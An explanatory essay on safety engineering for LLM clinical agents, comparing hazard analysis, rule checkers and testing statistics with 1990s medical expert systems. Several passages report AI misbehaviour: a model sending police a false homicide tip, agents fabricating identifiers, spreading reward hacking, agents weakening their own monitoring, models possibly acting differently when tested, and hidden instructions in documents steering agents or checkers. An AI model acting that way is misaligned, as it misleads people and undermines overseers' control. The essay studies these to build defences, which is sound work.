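Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions for the exercise prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal details and any destructive submission. They did not prohibit filling in and sending a form. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police learned of it only in October. The website had marked the message as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic thought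 the model had only been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone.

Someone had written a list of forbidden actions, but it did not cover the tip. No one could reasonably have expected a team to think of a murder tip line. But a HAZOP of "submit a form" on random web pages would very probably have led the team to ask who receives the form. A rule against sending anything to outsiders would then have covered the police without naming them, just as Hammond's generic rule covered pairs of drugs that nobody had listed. This is easier to see afterwards. In September, Anthropic had already written that its pre-release testing did not anticipate earlier, more serious incidents and that other gaps were likely.

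According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in the October report when it tested them. The tools are useful against repeats, but Anthropic already knows about those cases. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without internet access, an agent being evaluated can't submit a form to any outside website, including ones nobody has thought of.

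### Narrower tasks and tools

Fox had expected general systems to cause this kind of difficulty. In 2014 he told Muehlhauser that standard techniques like HAZOP were probably good enough for household robots and hospital "nursebots", which can do only a few simple things. He thought a system with general intelligence would face hazards that its designers often could not anticipate. Fox was optimistic, but he saw no convincing reason to think existing techniques could guarantee the safety of such a system, even one confined to medicine.

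Doshi and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by building narrower agents. They argue that it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent, whereas a developer can state them for one that only reschedules meetings. They accept that such an agent will be less autonomous and less useful. The LLM inside it is still general-purpose, but it can act only through its tools, provided that the limits on those tools hold.

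The clinic could restore much of the method for the chemotherapy agent's orders by giving it a fixed list of antibiotics, since a team can examine every drug on the list. Messages are harder to check because they are free text. The agent could tell a patient to stop taking a drug, or to stay at home with a fever. The clinic could restrict urgent advice to approved sentences, which the team could also check, but the agent would then be less help to a patient whose question didn't fit any of them.

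Patients are still complex when the agent's tools are narrow. Fox pointed out in the same interview that even a single medical specialty requires substantial knowledge from other specialties. A patient with a fever may have a transplanted kidney, or may live alone and be too confused to act on a message. The agent can harm that patient by missing one such fact, even if it uses all four tools as the clinic intended. A HAZOP team can add a row for the agent overlooking something important in the record, but the developers have nothing specific to test unless the team can name the fact.

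## Can safety rules be enforced on an agent that does not contain them?

After a HAZOP team writes "check every order against the kidney rule" next to a hazard, someone has to build the check. In an expert system, the rule could go into the knowledge base. An LLM agent has no knowledge base, so the check has to happen outside the model. Engineers in the 1990s also built some of their checks outside the knowledge base, although they could have put the rules in it.

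### Watchdogs, guardians and a safety bag

Fox and colleagues illustrate PROforma's "watchdogs" with a program for adults who arrive at an emergency department with acute asthma. Staff assess the attack as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening, and the program follows the matching branch of the guideline. Meanwhile, two watchdogs monitor the patient's record for adverse events and possible hazards. Without them, a patient whose mild attack got worse ten minutes later might stay on the wrong branch.

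Fox and Thomson proposed "guardian" functions, which could flag unusual use of a system or intervene in it. A guardian could intervene if an action looked inappropriate or if nobody had acted on a hazard. A program that only checks orders can't detect the second problem, for example when a patient has a fever and nobody has ordered anything.

They also wanted a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, with two audit trails. The clinical trail would hold the patient data, decisions and orders that might later need review. The operations trail would hold every internal step and outside message, with the time of each.

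The railways had a stricter design. An interlocking is the equipment that stops signals and points from sending two trains onto the same track. Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic one, ELEKTRA, in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes its two channels, which were deliberately designed differently. One channel worked out the commands for signals and points. The other, a small expert system called the safety bag, checked each command against separately written safety rules, and a command took effect only if it passed.

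All these designs rely on the fact that checking an action can be much easier than choosing it. Choosing an antibiotic requires knowledge of infections, resistance, allergies and the patient's history, while catching gentamicin after cisplatin requires a list of drugs and a few dates. Engineers can test such a small checking program thoroughly, and it works the same way however the larger system reached its choice. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) therefore recommends safety bags for AI that nobody can inspect. In one of its designs, a monitor hands control to an older, proven control program when something goes wrong. Engineers have to show that the monitor reacts early enough and that the older program can then keep the system safe.

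That work dealt with industrial plants and vehicles. A railway can reach a safe state fairly easily by setting every signal to stop, but a clinic has no such state. Refusing every order could kill a patient who has a fever and almost no white blood cells, so a medical checker must be able to pass a decision to a doctor as well as refuse an order.

### Checking one order

Suppose the clinic's chemotherapy agent tries to order gentamicin on 5 March for a patient who had cisplatin on 3 March. The check could go like this:

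1. The model produces a tool call that names the patient, drug, dose and start date. Ordinary software holds the call before it reaches the ordering system.
2. The checker looks up the drug in a dictionary that converts brand names and spellings into an active ingredient and its classes. Gentamicin is an aminoglycoside, a class that the clinic has marked as harmful to the kidneys.
3. The checker reads the patient's infusion dates from the treatment record and finds cisplatin two days earlier.
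4. It compares the gap with a limit. The rule that Hammond's group took from the protocols covers the time "during and immediately after" cisplatin, so an oncologist has to turn "immediately after" into a number, say seven days.
5. It allows the order, blocks it or refers it to a doctor, and logs the result.

| What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|
| No cisplatin in the last seven days | Allow |
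| Recent cisplatin, and a suitable alternative on the clinic's list | Block, and tell the agent which rule applied |
| Recent cisplatin, and bacteria that resist the alternatives | Refer to the oncologist on call |
| An unknown drug name, or no access to the treatment record | Refer to the oncologist on call |

The third row repairs a weakness in the original rule, which gave no warning when there was no alternative to gentamicin.

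Designers disagree about the last row. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets an action through if the checker crashes, so that faulty checks don't block good actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) blocks the action. In the clinic, letting it through could damage a patient's kidneys, and blocking it could leave an infection untreated over a weekend. Referring the decision to a doctor avoids both harms if the doctor answers in time.

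Such checks are fast and hard to manipulate. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a delay of milliseconds per rule for one system. A hidden instruction in a scanned letter might cause the agent to order gentamicin, but the checker never reads the letter, so it would still apply the same rule.

### What gets past the checker

If the order form has a comments box, the agent can order a harmless drug and write "give gent as well" in the box. The dictionary may not contain "gent", and the checker may not read comments. The clinic could remove the box or refer every order with a comment.

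The agent can also enter false information in a field. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents that had to establish a customer's identity before changing a booking sometimes made up the customer's identifier. A checker should therefore take the cisplatin dates from the treatment record and never from the agent.

Harm can build up over several orders that each look acceptable. An agent might order ibuprofen for an elderly patient on Monday, a scan with contrast dye on Tuesday and a diuretic on Wednesday. All three can strain the kidneys, and the combination is more dangerous than any one alone. To catch this, the checker must track earlier orders. The language that Mondl and colleagues used evaluates each request separately and can't yet handle rules about the sequence of actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and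 colleagues, 2026) found that only 5 of 93 enforceable rules needed this tracking. But most of those rules were for an airline and a car's voice assistant, and oncology has many limits on total dose, such as the one for bleomycin.

An agent can also do harm with words alone. It might message a patient to take ibuprofen for a fever, and the checker would receive no order. The clinic could hold the message as well, but a program that compares codes and dates can't interpret it. Hong and colleagues suggest fixed templates for some replies, but they found no way for a program to enforce a general rule against made-up information.

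Finally, the relevant rule may be missing or wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for agents' tools, warns that applying rules consistently does not make them correct or complete.

### Broken rules and harmful errors

Hong and colleagues tested rule checks on an agent that worked with simulated hospital records. They had LLMs draft a policy of 88 rules, partly using an automated STPA, and put the whole policy in the agent's instructions. The GPT-5 agent then did 300 routine tasks, such as looking up results and ordering drugs, under three conditions.

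| Condition | Runs that broke a checked rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| General tools for sending any request to the record system | 39% | 64% |
| Eight specific tools | 23% | 59% |
| Eight specific tools with rule checks | 0% | 67% |

The rate in the third condition had to be zero, because the checks that counted violations in the first two conditions blocked them in the third. The other two rates are more informative. The agent was given every rule and still broke at least one in a large share of runs, although nobody was trying to mislead it. When simulated users did try, the rate with the specific tools rose to 62 percent. Newer models will probably do better, since the rate on an airline benchmark fell from 52 percent with GPT-4o to 20 percent with GPT-5. The checks also did not reduce the number of completed tasks, which is encouraging.

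However, the checks covered only 23 of the 88 rules. A program could have enforced another ten, but the researchers left them out because writing the checks required medical knowledge they lacked, such as the right dose units for each drug. The cisplatin rule also requires such knowledge, so the experiment gives the least evidence about the rules that matter most to an oncology clinic.

Mondl and colleagues had an LLM translate the same 88 rules into formal ones, added some constraints from Hong's software, and replayed the recorded runs. Of the 300 runs that had passed Hong's checks, 167 broke at least one of the new rules. They present this as better coverage of the policy. But the new rules would have stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, one fewer than switching off the ordering system would have stopped, and the study did not measure whether an agent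 could still do its job under the new rules.

The best clinical test so far, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), measured harmful errors directly. Six LLM agents wrote radiology summaries, tumour board drafts and follow-up entries for 48 invented cases. Most cases also had a second version with a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Three radiologists had agreed in advance what each entry should and should not contain, and which errors could have immediate consequences for a patient.

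| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | No blocks |
| Permissions and 11 rules | 16.7% | 64% |
| Permissions, rules and a second LLM as checker | 13.2% | 68% |

The rules did prevent some serious mistakes. In one case, a scan had shown a blood clot in the lung and nobody had told the treating doctors. A rule blocked the agent from adding a note that a finding had been communicated, which it had taken from the report of a different examination. On average, though, the improvement from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance.

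The results differ because Hong and colleagues counted broken rules, and found none, while Eminovic and colleagues counted wrong entries. This is the 1990s distinction between soundness and safety. A program can check that a transfer letter exists, is current and belongs to the right patient, but a letter that passes all three checks can still name the wrong lung.

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, found the same gap. They applied five rule-based checks to clinical LLMs and withheld doubtful answers for a clinician to review. At most 6 percent of the answers that reached users broke a rule. When doubtful answers were not withheld, the rate ranged from 0 to 50 percent, depending on the model. In a later test, an emergency physician reviewed 30 answers that had passed the checks and judged 5 potentially harmful, for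 reasons such as a misread laboratory result. The sample was small and had only one reviewer, but none of the five errors was of a kind the checks could detect.

### The cost of a block

The patient still has an infection after the checker blocks an action, so the agent's next step matters. Sah and colleagues tested two small models with a checker that intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94 percent of runs, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5 percent of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they completed the task at most 21 percent of the time. The software made these results somewhat worse by letting an action through after three attempts, even if the checker still flagged it.

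More capable models recover better from a blocked action. Reddy and colleagues gave an airline agent four rule checks that returned a reason whenever they rejected an action. The share of tasks that GPT-5.2 completed correctly rose from 61 to 72 percent, because the model could correct forbidden changes that would otherwise have gone through without an error message. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan that a program verifies before the first tool call, and the agent can fall back on this plan after a block. This agent completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives and broke no rules.

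An agent can also respond to a block by fixing only what the checker flagged. In the radiology test, a high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with a justified block. Some agents deleted the rejected claim and resubmitted the misleading content around it.

Unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the radiology agents' success, because the agents could revise and try again. They are a much bigger problem if each one goes to a doctor. According to *MedGuardBench* (2026), the best of its LLM-based prescription checkers missed about 2 to 4 percent of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7 to 12 percent of safe ones, though the false-alarm rate may be too high because some of the labels were wrong. At these rates, if 10 of a clinic's next 1,000 orders were unsafe, the checker would probably catch nearly all of them but also flag 69 to 119 safe orders. A doctor who has dismissed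 ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm without reading it.

Fewer and narrower rules would help. One of Reddy's four checks was right all 161 times it fired, while another was right only 5 percent of the time. In the rules-only condition of the radiology test, a single rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks. It rejected any claim about a patient's status that had no check of its own. *MDIA* (2026) reports a similar problem in a medical question-answering system. The system checked drugs against the patient's condition during writing tasks, such as translating a leaflet. When the developers extended the check to every task, the system refused harmless educational questions that mentioned drugs, and its score fell by 13.8 points on a small sample.

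To let a clinic find its bad rules, an audit trail must record the orders that the checker stopped, the version of the rule, the data that the checker read and the doctor's decision after each referral. The clinic can then work out how often each rule was right. Blocked orders are also near misses, so a sudden increase in them may be the first sign that the vendor has changed the model. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* specifies a log of this kind, which covers both attempted and completed tool calls. The software can add entries but not change them, and cryptographic signatures reveal tampering.

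### A second LLM as the checker

An LLM could recognise "gent" in a comment and identify a message about ibuprofen as dangerous. In the radiology test, adding an LLM checker to the rules reduced high-severity errors by another 3.5 percentage points, about as much as the rules had on their own. The checker looked for problems that the rules could not express, such as a possible finding that the agent had recorded as definite.

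But an LLM checker has the same weaknesses that made a checker necessary. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 10 frontier LLMs and 5 specialised checking models on written safety policies and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another. A checker that reads the patient's letters can also follow an instruction hidden in them. In trials before the main radiology experiment, the LLM checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks that used such instructions, but it allowed only 16 or 17 of 20 correct sequences of actions.

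LLMs seem better at noticing that something is wrong than at working out what. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested one on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The LLM recognised every patient who had a medication problem, and wrongly flagged about 17 percent of those who had none. It got all the problems and remedies right in only 47 percent of patients. This suggests using an LLM to refer doubtful orders and messages to a doctor, and leaving the exact rules to ordinary software. The LLM should not be able to override the software's blocks, because a letter that persuaded the LLM could then get gentamicin past both.

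### When the agent and the checker fail together

Alcatel gave ELEKTRA's channels different designs to make them unlikely to contain the same mistake. The benefit can be large. If an agent gets 1 order in 100 wrong, the checker misses 1 wrong order in 20, and the two fail independently, then only 1 order in 2,000 is both wrong and undetected. But if half of the agent's wrong orders come from gaps in the patient's record, and the checker relies on the same record and misses all of those, the rate rises to about 1 in 190, more than ten times as high.

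Sah and colleagues used the same model as agent and checker, so the two probably shared many blind spots. But using a different model as the checker may not be enough. Eminovic and colleagues replaced their small checker with a much larger one from another company for two of the agents, and errors did not fall, though this result rests on a single run per agent. They suspect the remaining errors came from misleading documents that looked well supported, whichever model read them.

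A rule-based checker can make the same mistake as the agent if both rely on the same record. If the clinic's record omits cisplatin given at another hospital, the agent and the kidney rule will both be wrong. A second source of data might help, such as the other hospital's pharmacy system or a question to the patient, but building the checker differently would not.

A shared instruction can also lead agents into the same mistake. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Only 7 percent of agents working alone broke this rule. In teams, 33 percent broke it in the first round, before they could see each other's work. Vaid traced the difference to one line that only the teams received, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.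 When agents working alone got the same line, 30 of 68 broke the rule.

These agents were writing code, not checking each other's work, so the result may not carry over fully. Still, it is a good reason not to tell the agent that any order that passes the check will go through, and not to copy the agent's instructions into an LLM checker. An LLM checker should receive only the order and the patient's data, because the agent's reasoning might lead it to accept the same mistake. The checker must also run where the agent can't change it, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had sometimes weakened their own monitoring.

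### Removing the hazard

Safety engineers prefer measures that don't depend on a checker working. Their hierarchy of controls ranks protective measures from most to least reliable, and a clinic can apply it to the gentamicin hazard.

| Level | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | The agent has no tool for ordering antibiotics |
| Substitute something safer | The agent can order only antibiotics that spare the kidneys |
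| Engineering control | A separate program checks every order |
| Administrative control | The agent's instructions forbid gentamicin after cisplatin, or a doctor confirms each order |
| Protection for the person exposed | The patient gets extra fluid and frequent kidney tests |

Developers often start with the instructions because they are the easiest to write. But in Hong's results, replacing the general tools with eight specific ones cut the share of runs with a violation from 39 to 23 percent, even without added checks, though the agent also completed slightly fewer tasks.

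Substitution also has a drawback: a few patients will have bacteria that only gentamicin or a related drug can treat, and the agent could not order those drugs. The clinic could have the agent refer these patients to the oncologist, who can order gentamicin directly. The checker would then have far fewer dangerous orders to catch, but the clinic should keep it in case someone adds the wrong drug to the list.

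## What can testing show when there are no rules to inspect?

The checks around an agent stop only the errors that somebody has written a rule for. For everything else, such as noticing that a fever is urgent, the clinic relies on the agent and needs to know how often it goes wrong. The builders of an expert system could search its rules for errors before trying it on any cases. An LLM agent has no such rules to inspect, so the clinic has to rely almost entirely on trials.

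### Searching a rule base for errors

The survey *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) distinguishes verification (building the system right) from validation (building the right system). Programs could do much of the verification. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes an early one, written by ONCOCIN's developers. The program collects all the rules that set the same value, such as the dose of one drug, lists every condition they mention, and makes a table with a row for each combination of conditions.

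Here is a simplified, invented set of three rules:

1. If the blood counts are normal, give the full dose.
2. If the blood counts are normal and this is the first cycle after radiotherapy, give 75 percent of the dose.
3. If the blood counts are normal and this is not the first cycle after radiotherapy, give the full dose.

| Blood counts | First cycle after radiotherapy? | Rules that apply | Finding |
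|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 1 and 3 | Redundancy: both give the full dose |
| Normal | Yes | 1 and 2 | Contradiction: full dose and 75 percent |
| Low | No | None | Gap |
| Low | Yes | None | Gap |

Some of these findings may be harmless. If the author meant rule 1 as a default for when no other rule applies, it doesn't contradict rule 2. ONCOCIN had default rules, and its checker allowed for them. Redundant rules often slow a program only slightly, but a program that adds up evidence may count the same evidence twice. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) therefore calls such findings symptoms of probable errors and leaves the designer to diagnose them. The gaps in this example are clearly serious, because patients with low blood counts are the ones a full dose is most likely to harm.

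While the team was building ONCOCIN, regular runs of the checker suggested rules that the oncologist had overlooked. But more thorough checks could be slow. O'Keefe and O'Leary mention a program that needed 40 seconds to check 30 rules and 10 hours to check 370.

The larger problem is that the checker takes its table columns from the rules. In the gentamicin example, no rule mentioned cisplatin, so the table would have no column for it and no empty row to reveal the gap. A rule base can therefore pass as complete when it covers every combination of the factors its author thought of. Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, likewise valued logic for exposing conflicts in medical knowledge but warned that it could not guarantee medically sound content.

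Fox and Thomson went further, arguing that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base clinically complete or objectively correct, even in principle. It can only capture current professional and scientific opinion, which changes. They wanted competent reviewers to read the content and try the system on standard cases, and an independent person to sign off the system. A reviewer who knows about cisplatin might ask why none of the antibiotic rules mentions other drugs that harm the kidneys. Whether a review finds such a gap depends on what the reviewer knows and notices.

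### MYCIN against the specialists

Trials on cases raised a different difficulty, because specialists often disagree about the right treatment. In MYCIN's first two evaluations, experts approved of about 75 percent of its advice. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the book on MYCIN, this figure was hard to interpret because the experts knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter with it, and because nobody knew what score a good doctor would have got.

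The third evaluation dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had chosen from hospital records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed for all ten. The researchers added the treatment the patients had received and put all the prescriptions into the same format. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated them without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

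| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most specialists accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
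| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score was lower than in the earlier studies but still the highest in the group. The specialists disagreed too much for anyone to score near 100 percent. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rated penicillin alone unacceptable because they wanted to add a second drug.

The result is good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists, but weaker evidence that it was better, since it beat the best of them by only 2 ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main limitation. They had also deliberately chosen hard and varied cases, which made the comparison more demanding but meant the results could not show how often MYCIN would fail with ordinary patients.

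### How many cases are enough?

MYCIN missed no treatable infection in ten cases, but a system that misses one in ten would still get through ten cases without a miss about 35 percent of the time. If a system fails in a share p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

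(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n when n is large

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would need about 47,000 cases to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Long tasks make the requirement harder to meet. If an agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, about one 50-step run in 20 will contain an error, although many of these errors will be harmless. To reduce the rate to one run in 1,000, the agent could make only about one error in 50,000 steps. Real errors are often not independent, since an agent that misreads the drug chart at step 5 may rely on the misreading until step 50. The clinic should therefore count failures over whole runs.

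Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what testing can establish about software for aircraft and trains, where the requirement may be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They assumed that a program had run for some time without failing and that nobody knew anything else about it. It then has only an even chance of running for the same length of time again. Applied to cases, their formula is:

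chance of no failure in the next m cases = n / (n + m)

If the agent passes all 300 test cases, it has a 50 percent chance of handling its first 300 patients without a failure and a 9 percent chance of handling its first 3,000 without one.

Finding and fixing errors helps less and less, because the frequent ones turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which the estimated time between failures rose from about 290 units at the 40th failure to 1,050 at the 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold to achieve this less than fourfold improvement. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule this out was another long run without failures.

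Engineers certify aircraft by examining the design as well as by testing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows that if a thorough examination makes engineers 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, then n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. The examination thus makes each test count for about ten times as much. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an examination infeasible for machine learning because the inner workings are too opaque.

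The clinic can still learn more from its tests by using its hazard analysis to choose test cases. Suppose that one patient in 2,000 is on cisplatin and has an infection for which gentamicin would be the obvious drug. A random sample of 300 patients has only a 14 percent chance of including such a case, but the clinic can invent 300 patients like this. If the agent handles them all correctly, it probably fails in less than 1 percent of such cases, which puts the risk from this hazard below 1 in 200,000 patients. This works only for hazards that somebody has identified, and only if the invented patients resemble the real ones.

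Computers have made it easier to run large numbers of tests. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that doubt then shifts to other things, such as whether the procedure that decides if a test has passed is reliable. An LLM could quickly write 30,000 invented patients, but a doctor who spent five minutes on each result would need 2,500 hours. If the clinic uses another LLM as the judge and it detects only half of the agent's failures, a test run with no detected failures supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Adding more cases will not reveal a kind of failure that the judge never detects.

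### Tests that measure harm

Accuracy can be a misleading measure. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a program that predicts which firms will go bankrupt. In a given year, 95 to 98 percent of American firms don't, so a program that always predicts survival is at least 95 percent accurate but useless. Similarly, if 2 in 100 patients who feel unwell have a dangerous infection, an agent that tells everyone to rest is right 98 percent of the time.

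Several recent tests therefore score harm separately. The largest is NOHARM, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describe in *First, do NOHARM*. It starts from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Physicians made ten variants of each, giving 1,100 tasks in total. Each case has a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting a certain antibiotic. Specialists rated each option by how far its benefit outweighs its harm and how serious it would be to get it wrong.

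The researchers tested 20 LLMs and 4 clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 percent, so even the worst system was better than no advice. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. The order checks in the previous section can't catch these. *IatroBench* (2026), a smaller test with a preregistered analysis plan, similarly found higher average harm scores for omissions than for harmful advice in all six models tested. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful advice.

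NOHARM evaluates written advice, but an agent also has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 LLMs on these decisions using records from general practice. The agent could question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, diagnose, prescribe treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. Of the 485 test cases, 201 needed a referral.

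Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy, 70.0 percent, but failed to refer 67.2 percent of the patients who needed a referral. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer referrals, 40.3 percent, but also referred 71.8 percent of the patients a general practitioner could have treated. Reporting only one of these rates would make either model look much safer or more useful than it was. Newer models may do better, but a higher diagnostic score alone would not show it.

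Chen and colleagues also varied the number of actions available to the models. When the models could only diagnose and treat, they received all the other information at the start. As the researchers added actions, the models had to obtain more of that information themselves, and their diagnostic accuracy on the same cases fell by up to 21 percentage points. A model's score on exam-style questions can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do as an agent.

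At the failure rates in these studies, a few hundred cases are enough to show that a system is not ready to work alone. The statistical limits of testing matter more as systems improve. Suppose a future system made no severe errors in NOHARM's 1,100 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on its severe error rate would be about 0.3 percent. But the tasks consist of 11 versions of each of 100 original cases. If a system that handles one version of a case nearly always handles the other ten, the bound is closer to 3 percent.

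### When the results don't carry over

All of these calculations assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the patients the agent will see. Chen and colleagues kept only cases that two senior physicians had validated and whose diagnosis the recorded evidence could confirm. That makes the scoring fairer but removes some of the ambiguous patients who make general practice difficult. NOHARM's cases leave in more of the gaps and distracting information. When physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse, whereas an expert system would have ignored any detail that its rules didn't mention.

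The software around the model matters too. The NOHARM researchers tried some of the cases by hand in the products that clinicians use. Wherever they could compare the results with those from automated tests, the products did worse, although the tests took place on different dates. A clinic should test the whole system it will use, including its own record software and instructions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) similarly gives agents long tasks in a working record system and checks whether their actions changed the records correctly. An agent that writes "I have ordered a blood count" without ordering one would fail this check.

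Updates limit how much evidence a clinic can collect. At 40 patients a day, it would take 750 days to see 30,000, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. The old results count towards the new model only as far as the two are similar, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. A vendor's good record helps only modestly. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, their formula gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. For a vendor whose last five models all met the clinic's standard, that is an 86 percent chance that the sixth will meet it.

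A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and developers have seen signs of this in some of their models. This doesn't prove that such a model behaves differently with real patients, but if it is more careful when it suspects a test, 30,000 perfect results show only how it behaves when it is being careful, and another 30,000 would not help. MYCIN could not have had this problem, because none of its rules depended on whether the patient was real.

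The agent may recognise invented patients by their tidy records and unlikely names. The clinic could instead run the agent alongside its doctors on current patients, with software that records the agent's orders without carrying them out. The agent would then see what it would see in use, at least until its first order had no effect. The clinic could also compare how often the safety checker blocks orders in tests and in ordinary use. A much higher rate in ordinary use would be a warning, whether the agent had recognised the tests or the test cases were unrealistic.

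### Can researchers read the model instead?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do. If it succeeded completely, engineers could examine an LLM as they once examined a rule base, and each test would again provide stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby judged this infeasible in a report first published in 2024. Researchers have since learned more about what individual parts of a model respond to, but this is still far from enough to predict what the agent will do.

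For the gentamicin hazard, an engineer could look for the part of the model that represents the danger to the kidneys and suppress it while the agent treats a patient on cisplatin. If the agent then orders gentamicin, that part was probably preventing the order. However, this result covers only one patient's record. The engineer has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the same part prevents the order for a patient with a longer record or a second infection, so this method also relies on sampling cases.

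Interpretability is more promising for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If an engineer discovers that the agent's choice of drug depends on the patient's surname, the clinic has good reason to reject the agent, even if it has passed every test. Researchers could also look for an internal signal that the model is treating a case as a test, suppress it, and see whether the agent's orders change. If they do, the clinic knows not to trust the earlier results, but if they don't, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong signal.

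Making a model perfectly readable would not solve the problem that Fox and Thomson described. An LLM has probably learned far more medicine than any rule base contained, but a reviewer would still need to know which warnings to look for, including those that medicine has not yet discovered.

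## Can a clinician still be the last safeguard?

Testing misses some dangerous errors, and people usually expect a doctor to catch them. The expert systems of the 1990s also relied on a qualified person to decide whether to follow the program's advice. Hammond and colleagues described OaSiS's suggestions as the basis for a negotiated treatment plan, so the doctor and the program could each catch the other's mistakes.

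American regulators made the same assumption. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a policy on which software counted as a medical device and how to regulate it, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019). The draft largely exempted programs that allowed "competent human intervention", meaning that a qualified person could check the output before it affected a patient. The FDA later dropped the policy because software had become too varied and complex for one document, according to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*.

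The idea survives in American law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that software for clinicians escapes regulation as a device only if, among other things, it lets them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. ONCOCIN could meet that condition by displaying its rules. It is much less clear that an LLM can, because its stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation.

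### What a reviewer needs

A doctor can stop a bad order only under certain conditions, which a 1990s system met more easily than the chemotherapy clinic's agent does.

| The doctor needs | With a 1990s advisory system | With an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The doctor consults the program about one patient | Dozens of orders may be waiting for approval |
| Skill | The doctor treats similar patients without the program | The doctor may rarely make these decisions any more |
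| Independent information | The doctor has seen the patient and may have typed in the data | The doctor may see only the agent's summary |
| Reasons that can be checked | The program shows the rules it used | The agent's explanation may leave out the real cause |

A clinician checking an agent's proposal needs information that doesn't come from the agent, and this need is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent misses the cisplatin in a patient's record, summarises the record without it and proposes gentamicin. An oncologist who reads only the summary will find the proposal sensible, however skilled or careful they are.

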